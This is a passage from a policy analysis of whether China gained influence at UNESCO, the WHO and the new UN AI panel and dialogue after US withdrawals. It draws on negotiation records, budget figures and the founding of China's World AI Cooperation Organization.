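Voluntary contributions are better evidence of what a government wants, because it chooses both the amount and the purpose. Cottiero and Haggard report that China was increasing its voluntary contributions by 2020, but they give no earlier figures. The money has supported education projects in Africa with Chinese institutions, heritage sites in China, and Silk Road activities that complement the Belt and Road programme. China's interest in UNESCO goes back at least to 2014, when Xi Jinping visited the agency and it made his wife, Peng Liyuan, a special envoy.

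In March 2018, after the United States had given notice but before it left, UNESCO appointed Xing Qu, a Chinese diplomat, as deputy director-general. Another Chinese official, Qian Tang, had run UNESCO's education work since 2010. He was China's candidate for director-general in 2017, but the day after Washington announced its exit, Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that Beijing had withdrawn him. China therefore already had one of the agency's most senior officials before the announcement, and Qu's post was slightly more senior than Tang's.

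China also gained while the United States was a member. In November 2023, four months after the American return, UNESCO's members approved a new institute for science and technology education in Shanghai. Cottiero and Haggard criticise UNESCO's 2017 decision to put Hoh Xil, a plateau where Tibetan nomads live, on the World Heritage list at China's request, and its removal in February 2025 of a Uyghur linguist from a conference programme. The United States was a member both times.

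American diplomats may still have prevented other outcomes at UNESCO. *China Flexes Muscles at UNESCO, Just as Trump Walks Away*, a World Trade Scanner summary of a New York Times report, describes the United States as a buffer against Chinese efforts to influence education, heritage decisions and AI. That is plausible, but the summary doesn't identify an AI decision that would have gone differently without the Americans.

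### Who wrote the AI recommendation

UNESCO's members commissioned the text in November 2019, eleven months after the United States left. The Director-General, Audrey Azoulay of France, chose 24 independent experts in March 2020, and by April they were writing a first draft, according to UNESCO (2020). They came from all of the agency's regions. One was Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, according to *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs.

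After a public consultation, 48 member states and two observers sent comments, and UNESCO's staff revised the draft. Governments then negotiated it online in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) lists about 300 participants from 102 member states and 49 observers. The United States and the Holy See were the only non-member states that attended. Observers could speak but not block a consensus. The report records a comment by one observer, an association of university teachers, but none by the American delegation.

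Much of the bargaining took place between the two sessions, in more than 40 hours of talks on over 300 amendments. A Kuwaiti diplomat was the chair, and the other officers came from Namibia, Spain, Slovenia, Mexico and Bangladesh. The Netherlands, Kuwait and Japan helped pay for the sessions. China held none of these posts, and the report doesn't list it as a donor.

Russia and Iran objected most often, and they usually lost:

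- Both wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights". The other members kept it.
- Both wanted open data to depend on domestic legislation. A large majority refused.
- Russia disliked the term "gender diversity", which it said not all countries recognise. The term stayed.
- Iran wanted protection against "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions imposed by one country. The others refused, and offered a mention of multilateralism instead.
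- Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis", and the others agreed.

Iran's proposal on sanctions is an especially useful test of the vacuum hypothesis, because the United States was its obvious target and had no vote. Other governments rejected the proposal anyway because they thought it went beyond UNESCO's mandate.

The report never names China as proposing or opposing anything. But it mostly names countries that asked for a concern to be recorded, and it attributes many other proposals to "some Member States". China could have made some of those proposals, or it could have been content with the draft. The report therefore doesn't rule out quiet Chinese influence, which makes the wording of the rules more important.

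### How the text changed

The table compares the experts' September 2020 draft of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with the version that members adopted in November 2021.

| Subject | Experts' draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No provision | No one should use AI for either |
| Local customs and religious traditions | Governments should respect them | The same, but "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights" |
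| Data | "Data sovereignty" | "National sovereignty", with a framework that keeps individuals in control of their personal data |
| Grounds of discrimination | Include sexual orientation and gender identity | Name neither, but add "any other grounds" |
| International law | Governments should create a legal framework for cooperation on AI | Not in the chapter on cooperation |
| Legal force | Governments should apply the text | Governments should apply it "on a voluntary basis" |

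The first two changes are hard to reconcile with Chinese authorship. China's government has long argued that each country should apply human rights according to its own conditions, which is close to what Russia and Iran wanted here, but the members moved the other way. In April, Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group in London, had warned in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) that an approach based on "ethics" could let governments avoid their duties under human rights law. By August, the group judged that the final text rested more firmly on that law, though it still disliked vague terms such as "just" societies.

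The change on data is more ambiguous. Members removed the phrase "data sovereignty", which suits China because it wants states to control data within their borders. But the adopted text still recognises that governments can regulate data passing through their territory. European governments want that power too, so the text doesn't show who asked for this provision.

The draft included a value called "living in harmony and peace", which the members renamed "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The rapporteur's report traces one of the paragraphs under the original heading to Ubuntu, an African philosophy of shared humanity. The reference to harmony may therefore not reflect Zeng's influence, although China's own AI principles of 2019 also begin with harmony.

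The list of prohibited grounds for discrimination did move away from Western preferences when sexual orientation and gender identity were removed. A Biden administration delegation would probably have fought to keep them. But conservative governments in several regions oppose such references, so the change can be explained without Chinese pressure, and European members accepted the shorter list.

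### Why China could accept the ban

The adopted text states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China's support surprised AI ethicists, according to Biometric Update's *AI ethics keeps getting more complex and surprising*. Many of them associated social scoring with China's social credit system.

Brussee, in *China’s social credit score*, argues that China's social credit system is more myth than reality, and that other, more invasive forms of surveillance deserve more concern. If so, a ban on social scoring required little change from China. A ban on mass surveillance should have required more, but the text defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, and it is not binding. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the countries that adopted the text were known to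 use AI for mass surveillance. China's agreement is therefore weak evidence of what its government wanted, since it could approve the text and carry on as before.

The ban most likely came from Europe. The European Commission proposed a law against social scoring by public authorities in April 2021, while UNESCO's members were negotiating. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* noted that the UNESCO text followed soon after that proposal, and Global Partners Digital thought the new wording matched the EU's efforts. The rapporteur's report doesn't record which member suggested it.

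### Comparison with the OECD principles

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in May 2019. The United States took part and supported them. Under the principles, those who develop and use AI should respect human rights and democratic values, explain how their systems reach results, keep them secure, and accept responsibility for them. A month later the G20, which includes China, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's.

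UNESCO's recommendation covers the same topics as the OECD principles but goes much further. It asks governments to require ethical impact assessments, opposes legal personality for AI systems, and discusses energy use, gender and culture. The OECD principles don't rule out any particular use of AI. The first Trump administration wanted light regulation, so it would probably have resisted much of the additional material. If the absence of the United States changed the recommendation, it most likely made the text more European.

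UNESCO's text is in one respect closer to what China might prefer. It mentions democracy mostly in passing, whereas the OECD text puts democratic values alongside human rights. But China had accepted the OECD's wording on democratic values in the G20 version, in talks that included the United States. China evidently doesn't consider such phrases worth opposing in non-binding texts.

UNESCO's later recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or alter brain activity, could serve as a control. Members adopted it in November 2025, when the United States had announced its exit but was still a member. If governments changed that draft in much the same directions as the AI draft, American membership probably had little effect on either.

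### The Biden administration's case for returning

In April 2022, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told a Senate committee that UNESCO was setting norms for AI. The Algemeiner's *Blinken* (2022) quotes him as saying that if the United States wasn't there, someone else would be, "and that someone is probably China". In March 2023 he asked Congress for $150 million to rejoin UNESCO. New Vision's *Blinken seeks US funds for UN culture agency to counter China* (2023) quotes him as saying of the agency's work on AI, "We want to be there."

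*Blinken seeks US funds for UNESCO to counter China*, an AFP report carried by Hürriyet Daily News, summarised Blinken's argument as being that American absence was "letting China write rules on artificial intelligence". In the remarks it quoted, he said only that UNESCO was working on AI rules, that China was its largest contributor, and that the United States was not at the table. All three statements were true, but they don't establish that China was writing the rules.

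The recommendation, which members had adopted 16 months earlier, gives little support to the stronger claim. Its human rights protections became stronger during the negotiations. It also opposes practices that critics associate with China, and Russia and Iran were the members most often recorded as objecting to its wording.

Blinken may have been thinking of future rules, perhaps on AI in schools, where China is better placed. It hosted the 2019 conference in Beijing that produced UNESCO's first consensus document on AI and education. In December 2021, two weeks after members adopted the ethics text, it was due to host another forum on the subject in Qingdao, according to Saudi Gazette (2021). Cottiero and Haggard warn that China can take the lead on standards for AI in education, and that these could conflict with Western preferences, but they give no example of a standard that has done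 so.

House Republicans raised a similar objection after the United States had rejoined. The State Department had justified paying UNESCO partly as a way to counter Chinese influence. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO* (2023), the Republicans complained that the department offered only "vague notions" about needing a seat at the table. That criticism was fair, at least on AI. The department could have made a stronger case by pointing to particular drafts and explaining what American delegates meant to change.

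China's behaviour is better evidence for Blinken's argument. Members approved the American return in mid-2023 by 132 votes to 10, and China was among the 10, according to Wong in the South China Morning Post. China would have had little reason to oppose American membership so openly if it had expected that membership to make no difference. But the vote may also have been a protest, since China's delegate complained that the United States had gone years without paying its dues.

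### Effects on governments

UNESCO developed a readiness assessment to help governments apply the recommendation. It reviews a country's laws, skills and infrastructure for AI, and dozens of countries have used it. During the negotiations, Russia complained that the provisions on monitoring and evaluation were too extensive, and other members replied that UNESCO would work only with interested governments. Officials can use a completed assessment as a list of things to fix, but they are not obliged to act on it.

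The clearest link between UNESCO's work and legislation is in Chile. UNESCO says its recommendations played a role in the country's national AI policy and in a bill to regulate AI. However, the bill sorts AI systems by risk much as the EU's AI Act does, so UNESCO's influence is hard to separate from the EU's.

The AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring, but the Commission had proposed that ban before UNESCO adopted its text. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch regretted that the Commission's draft lacked UNESCO's language on mass surveillance. The final Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, a narrower rule than UNESCO's general ban.

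The last step in the vacuum argument is therefore weak here, as it was for the 2012 telecoms treaty. Even if many more countries had turned the recommendation into law, their rules would have looked more European than Chinese.

### Since the 2025 announcement

In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again. Cottiero and Haggard report that a White House spokeswoman accused the agency of "pro-China bias", among other faults. The Biden administration had also cited Chinese influence, but as a reason to rejoin.

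UNESCO expected less financial damage this time. China Daily reports that the agency had diversified its funding since 2018 and that the American share of its total budget had fallen to 8 percent. Azoulay credited steady support from many governments and private donors. Losing future arrears payments may hurt more, since the Biden administration had planned to pay over $600 million that the United States owed.

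Members elected Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptian archaeologist and former minister, to succeed Azoulay in November 2025. China put forward no candidate but has courted him since. In talks with El-Enany, it called for closer cooperation on AI, open science and digital education, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In September 2026 El-Enany suggested that UNESCO could moderate the global debate on AI risks, as Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026) reports. The UN's newer AI bodies aim for a similar role.

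China's most visible gain came in April 2026, when UNESCO appointed Qun Chen, a Chinese professor, to run its education work. Brookings' *As the US steps out of UNESCO, China steps up* (2026) treats the appointment as confirmation that China is taking the United States' place. But the history of this post is close to the opposite of what the vacuum hypothesis predicts. Qian Tang, who is also Chinese, held it from 2010 to 2018, when the United States was a member. Stefania Giannini, an Italian, took over in 2018 and stayed throughout the American absence that followed.

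Chen could still influence what UNESCO recommends about AI in schools. Brookings expects China's experience to inform that work, and notes that China has limited children's use of mobile devices and moved to restrict AI companions. Such ideas also have support outside China. Australia, for example, has banned social media for children under 16. If UNESCO's future guidance resembles Chinese policy, that could reflect Chen's influence or a worry that many governments share.

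## The World Health Organization: money and a pandemic treaty after the American exit

The WHO does not regulate technology, but it offers two kinds of evidence that UNESCO does not. The United States was still its largest donor when it announced its exit, so the WHO's accounts show who replaces the money when a member leaves. A few months after American delegates stopped attending, the other members also completed a binding pandemic agreement that covers the sharing of virus samples and vaccine technology.

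### Two notices and one exit

Trump halted American funding for the WHO in April 2020 and gave a year's notice of withdrawal that July. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office in January 2021, before it took effect. Trump signed a new withdrawal order on 20 January 2025. During the year of notice that followed, the United States stopped its payments and withdrew its staff, and the administration declared the exit complete on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its weakness under political pressure from members.

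The United States may not have legally left the WHO. Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) reports that the WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but that when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave one year's notice and paid its dues. It owed $278 million for 2024 and 2025 and refused to pay. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all members, moved to suspend American voting rights by 2027 over the debt, Health Policy Watch reported. Argentina has also announced its departure, but the Assembly declined to recognise it.

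### American and Chinese money

Like UNESCO, the WHO receives dues, which it can spend as it chooses, and voluntary contributions, most of which are tied to particular projects. The figures below come from Polskie Radio, WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) and Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

| | United States | China |
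|---|---|---|
| Total for 2022–23 | Over $1.2 billion | Just over $156 million |
| Voluntary contributions, 2024 | $447.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Dues for 2025 | $130 million, unpaid | $87.6 million |
| Dues for 2026 | $155.6 million, no payment expected | $137.8 million |

Some of the American money may never have arrived. The WHO generally records a gift as income when the donor signs a binding agreement, not when it pays. In 2024 it set aside $335 million for sums it might not receive, up from $5 million the year before. The document doesn't name the donors, but the United States is the most likely. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that the United States provided $958 million in 2024–25, but that figure seems to include about $260 million in dues the country never paid.

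The American exit made China the largest payer of WHO dues but did not raise China's bill, because the WHO, unlike UNESCO, still bills the United States for its 22 percent share. China's bill rose from $87.6 million to about $138 million for two other reasons. A 20 percent increase in everyone's dues, the latest in a series that members agreed to in principle in 2022, added about $17 million. A new scale for dividing dues among members added the other $33 million by raising China's share from just over 15 percent to 20 percent.

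China also argued against paying higher dues. Its officials cited a "sluggish" world economy and, at a WHO Executive Board meeting in early 2025, complained that they lacked clear information about the increase, Health Policy Watch reported. They may only have been bargaining, but a government that wanted to buy influence with its dues would have had little reason to object to the increase.

### The Chinese pledges

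Three Chinese pledges often appear as evidence that China is replacing the United States.

In April 2020, after Trump halted American funding, China promised the WHO $30 million on top of an earlier $20 million. The combined $50 million was far less than the several hundred million dollars the United States had been giving each year.

In May 2020 Xi Jinping promised $2 billion over two years to fight the pandemic around the world, according to Think Global Health, though Taiwan News described the money as an increase in China's commitment to the WHO. The pledge included only $100 million for COVAX, the vaccine-sharing scheme that the WHO supported. Only 8 percent of the vaccine doses China distributed abroad went through COVAX, so China kept control over which countries received most of them.

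In May 2025 a Chinese vice-premier promised the WHO another $500 million over five years. A spokesperson for China's mission in Geneva said this included mandatory dues, voluntary donations and support for other projects, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, though Axios' *China looks to grow its influence over WHO* (2025) described it as a gift. Pete Baker of the Center for Global Development told The Star that he thought it was mainly the increase in China's dues. That increase comes to about $250 million over five years, so up to half of the pledge could be money China owed anyway. China's total dues over the same period will be about $690 million, so if the pledge counts all of them, it contains no gift.

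It is also unclear how much China has paid. *一毛未付？* (2026), an October article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, called the amount delivered a mystery. Taiwan's press has reasons to be hard on Beijing, but in June The Star, using a report from Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, had found the same gap in the public records. The payments may be hard to find because some of them are ordinary dues. China's voluntary contributions in 2025 came to only $3 million, and it ranked tenth in total contributions.

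### A smaller agency

Other countries have replaced only part of the American money. At the 2025 Assembly, Switzerland pledged $40 million, Sweden $13.5 million, Angola $8 million and Qatar $6 million. With money from foundations and others, the new pledges for 2025–2028 came to just over $170 million, excluding China's. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* reports that higher dues should bring in another $90 million a year. Averaged over the four years, the pledges and higher dues come to about $130 million a year, a little over a quarter of the roughly $480 million the United States had been due to provide. China's higher dues account for more than half of the $90 million, so it did more than most members to replace the lost money, even if unwillingly.

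European governments have not made up the rest. Britain gave $240 million in voluntary contributions in 2024, almost a hundred times as much as China, and most of it was flexible. Germany gave $161 million, but its government is now cutting global health spending while its defence budget grows (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*). Germany's dues to the WHO will rise only slightly.

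The WHO therefore cut its main budget for 2026–27 by 21 percent, from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* that 2,507 people had left the WHO's staff by March 2026, about half of them because it had abolished their posts. By May, the fund that pays for the first days of an emergency response held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million. That month the WHO declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda.

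The WHO has also given up some of its work. According to Think Global Health, it ended its scientific leadership of some tuberculosis trials and moved certain disease surveillance operations to Germany. The American exit caused much but not all of this. Other Western governments were cutting aid at the same time, and 46 members besides the United States failed to pay their 2025 dues within the year.

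In September 2026, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that the agency was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, according to РИА Новости's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). The worst may be over, since the WHO had found 90 percent of its reduced main budget by May, but it reached that level mostly by planning to do less.

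### The pandemic agreement of May 2025

Governments began negotiating a pandemic agreement in 2022, after many poorer countries had waited months for COVID-19 vaccines that rich countries already had. American delegates took part until January 2025, when Trump ordered them to stop. The other countries agreed on the text in April, so the United States missed about three months of a three-year negotiation. It was still formally a member when the Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May. The case is therefore evidence about the effects of leaving near the end, after a country has influenced much of the draft.

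France and South Africa chaired the final stage of the negotiations. In a committee vote the day before adoption, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland. China supported the agreement.

The agreement's text doesn't show who proposed each clause, so it is only indirect evidence of what China sought. In its exit statement, the United States complained that China had refused to hand over genetic sequences from early COVID-19 patients and information about laboratories in Wuhan. The agreement gives the WHO no power to demand such material or to send inspectors into a country that doesn't want them. That fairly clearly suits China, but it also suits the many other governments that guard their sovereignty. A related clause, which states that the WHO cannot order lockdowns or change national laws, was already in the draft while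 the Americans were negotiating, and it addressed a fear common among American conservatives.

Technology transfer is a better test, because governments settled the issue after the Americans had left. The term refers to a company sharing the know-how for making a vaccine or drug with manufacturers elsewhere. Developing countries wanted firm commitments, while European governments with large drug industries wanted companies to remain free to refuse. The final text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. This was close to what the Biden administration had wanted, even though the United States had left the talks, because other countries with the same interest stayed to defend it.

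China probably had mixed interests in the clause. It often speaks for developing countries, but it has large vaccine makers that might not want to give away their methods.

### Pathogen sharing

The agreement can't take effect yet because governments left its hardest subject to an annex. Under the planned system, a country that finds a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and the virus's genetic sequence. In return, companies that join would make vaccines, tests and treatments available in a pandemic, with a target of 20 percent of their production, at least half of it donated. Countries can sign only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

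Talks on the annex began in July 2025 and have missed their first deadline, the May 2026 Assembly. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the positions at the start of the November session. African countries wanted samples and data to stay under the control of the countries or regions that supply them. Manufacturers would have to accept conditions on using the data and sign contracts with the WHO to share the benefits. Pakistan and India, each speaking for a region, also insisted that countries should not have to share pathogens unless they were assured of benefits in return.

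*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, and even how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. They reached no consensus but told Ramakrishnan that their views were converging. After the two-week session in November, Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

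This dispute is mainly between countries that expect to supply pathogens and countries with large drug industries. China could belong to either group. The American exit may make it slightly easier for the pathogen-supplying countries to win, since it removes one of the strongest opponents of binding duties on companies, but European governments and Japan can still object.

The American absence could do more damage once the annex is finished. The United States has many of the world's leading vaccine companies, and its government runs one of the main public databases of genetic sequences. If a company can download a new virus's sequence from that database, it has less reason to sign a contract with the WHO. Pakistan's delegate responded to a version of this argument in November, saying that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as lawful, timely and traceable access. Even if that is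 right, the system would deliver fewer vaccines if American companies stayed out.

### Predictions of a Chinese takeover

The prediction that China would take over the WHO predates the American exit. An April 2020 article was headlined *Trump's withdrawal of U.S. funding would make China WHO's biggest benefactor* (Barrett, 2020). Later that year a Reuters analysis, which Taiwan News summarised, found that China was struggling to benefit from American withdrawals, including those from UNESCO and the Paris climate agreement. Paul Haenle, who ran a Carnegie research centre in Beijing, told Reuters that China had tried hard to exploit the American retreat but had difficulty turning its growing influence into foreign policy success. Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, blamed China's aggressive diplomacy. China had also lost goodwill over its early handling of COVID-19 and its crackdown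 in Hong Kong.

The Reuters analysis is useful evidence that China does not gain automatically, but it only partly tests the effect of leaving the WHO. The United States was still a member in 2020, and the analysis measured China's general diplomatic success more than its influence inside any one body. The obstacles it found were also partly specific to that year.

Think Global Health predicted more carefully in early 2025 that China could gain influence at the WHO without matching American money. It could win support in developing countries through its health projects there, and place its citizens in jobs that Americans had left. This is plausible, and budget figures can't refute it. Counting senior staff by nationality before and after 2025 would help test it, although the WHO has abolished many posts, which leaves fewer vacancies. A year and a half later, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's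 *Words Without Money* (2026) found that China's material commitments to the UN system had hardly changed, and that it was withholding contributions and supporting budget cuts.

China's influence at the WHO is easiest to see in how the organization treats Taiwan. Taiwan is also why Claus Soong expected Beijing to take an interest in leading it. But Taiwan lost its observer status at the Assembly in 2017, when the United States was a full member and the largest donor.

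Since the American exit, the WHO has so far looked more like an organization in decay than one taken over by China. By Heinkelmann-Wild's measure, the unfilled budget gap would be enough to count the WHO as decayed, even though its meetings continue. In the talks over pandemic rules, France, South Africa and Brazil did much of the leading. China has become more prominent as the largest payer of dues, but the American absence did not clearly change the wording of any clause in the agreement.

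The election of Tedros's successor in May 2027 could change this. By October, China had nominated Song Li, a public health official, although The Star had reported in June that another Chinese candidate was unlikely because Margaret Chan of Hong Kong had led the WHO from 2007 to 2017. If Song wins, American absence may have helped, since Washington would almost certainly have campaigned for someone else. But Chan won the post twice while the United States was a member, so a victory for Song would not by itself show that China needed the Americans to leave.

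## The UN's AI panel and dialogue, and China's own AI organisation

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The United States has opposed them since shortly afterwards, though it is still a member of the Assembly that oversees them. When it left the WHO, it took away money and staff the agency relied on, but the AI bodies had no such American support to lose. China supports them and has also founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai.

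### What the two bodies can do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

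The panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The resolution gives governments no power to edit or approve the report. It also sets no procedure for settling disagreements among the panel's members, and Britain has urged the panel to agree on one and publish it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days. Its two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, which nobody votes on. Neither the dialogue nor the UN's AI panel deals with military AI.

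The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is more ambitious, because its co-chairs must consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the panel and the dialogue. During that review, the Assembly can also decide whether the two should continue. Until then, neither produces a text that governments negotiate, so a rival has little wording to influence.

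### The American objections

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States could have demanded one, as it did at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

American opposition became public within a month. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* traces it to a Security Council debate on 24 September, the day before the dialogue's formal launch. In a statement on military AI that year, the US government called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

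On 12 February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

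The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members cast no recorded vote. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

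AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that eight days later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI". This objection fits a regulator better than a panel that is not even allowed to recommend policies. The administration may be more worried about what the two bodies could become than about what they do now.

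The United States nevertheless took part in the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 170 countries sent representatives, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Many sent ministers, while the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as working-level participation.

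Strickland argued that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security fast enough to keep up with the technology. She also promoted spreading the "full AI stack", everything from chips to applications, to partner countries. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she does not repeat the complaint that the UN had exceeded its mandate. The United States therefore used its presence in Geneva mainly to promote an alternative to global governance.

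### What Europe, developing countries and China obtained

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution. The table compares its text with the stated aims of the EU and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that often negotiates together with China.

| Group | Aim | Provision in the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| EU | An independent panel | Members serve as individuals and disclose conflicts of interest |
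| EU | A dialogue open to more than governments | Companies, researchers and civil society take part, but governments also have their own segment |
| Group of 77 and China | Help with building AI skills and infrastructure | A main topic of the dialogue, but no new UN budget |
| Group of 77 and China | Inclusion of developing countries | Geographical balance, a developing-country co-chair for each body, and donor-funded travel |
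| Group of 77 and China | Respect for sovereignty | No mention |

The EU got most of what it wanted in the design of the two bodies. Developing countries got their subjects onto the agenda, but under the resolution, UN staff must support the work from existing resources. The Group of 77's delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", which suggests it had asked for more.

China's influence is harder to isolate. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a Chinese-led one on building AI capacity. The 2025 resolution cites both and includes both subjects in its topics for the dialogue. It also lists open-source software and open AI models, which suits China because its companies release many of them. But poorer countries and many Western researchers also want free models.

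China has not taken the leading posts. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist whose conviction for "cyber libel" came up in the debate over the cybercrime convention. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first dialogue. The nationality limit allows China and the United States at most two each of the panel's 40 members. American scientists can serve whatever their government thinks of the panel.

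### Chinese priorities and the panel's first report

In February China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The panel finished its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Tanner and colleagues write that the report attributes the AI divide between countries to unequal power to influence the technology as well as unequal access to it. This is fairly close to China's argument.

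The report also found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. Chinese officials can use the American share to support their complaints about a monopoly, but China has more of this computing power than all the remaining countries combined, so it is hardly one of the excluded countries.

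One of the seven subject areas in the UN panel's report covers human rights, information and democracy. The report also warns that AI agents are rapidly becoming able to do longer software tasks, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which experts thought the report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

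The emphasis on the AI divide can also be explained without Chinese influence. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other types put safety first. In Geneva, Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance", and Pakistan's minister demanded a voice in writing the rules. A panel with no Chinese members would probably have heard much the same from developing countries.

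Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the first report does not show that the panel is independent. The panel could address part of this criticism by publishing its drafting procedures, as Britain suggested.

There is little available evidence that China influenced the dialogue. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency with strong reason to publicise a Chinese success, did not credit China with any proposal in its short account of the meeting. A proper test would compare China's submissions with the co-chairs' summary, and later with the understandings that governments negotiate in 2027. It would also need to check which of China's requests other countries had made independently.

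China has been more active on the edges of the UN process. In November 2025 it joined Pakistan and Zambia in hosting an AI governance event at the UN's Geneva headquarters (Valovaya, 2025, *Director-General's remarks at the Opening of the "Geneva Dialogue"*). In July 2026 a Chinese research institute used the ITU's AI summit, also in Geneva, to invite organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models. If many accept, Chinese researchers could gain some influence over how others measure AI. That would have little to do with the American vote against the panel, since the United States is active in the ITU.

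### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned that a few countries or companies might monopolise AI. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models among the benefits WAICO offers.

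That autumn, Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The United States skipped the leaders' session, which closely fits the old warning about the empty American chair. But Li had made the proposal about three months earlier, a month before the General Assembly created its panel and dialogue, so the American vote against the panel can't have prompted it. The Trump administration's broader hostility to international organisations may have encouraged it.

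Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, which will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote cooperation on AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary doesn't give the organisation's voting rules, budget or powers. Those details will matter because China could have special voting power, as it does in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

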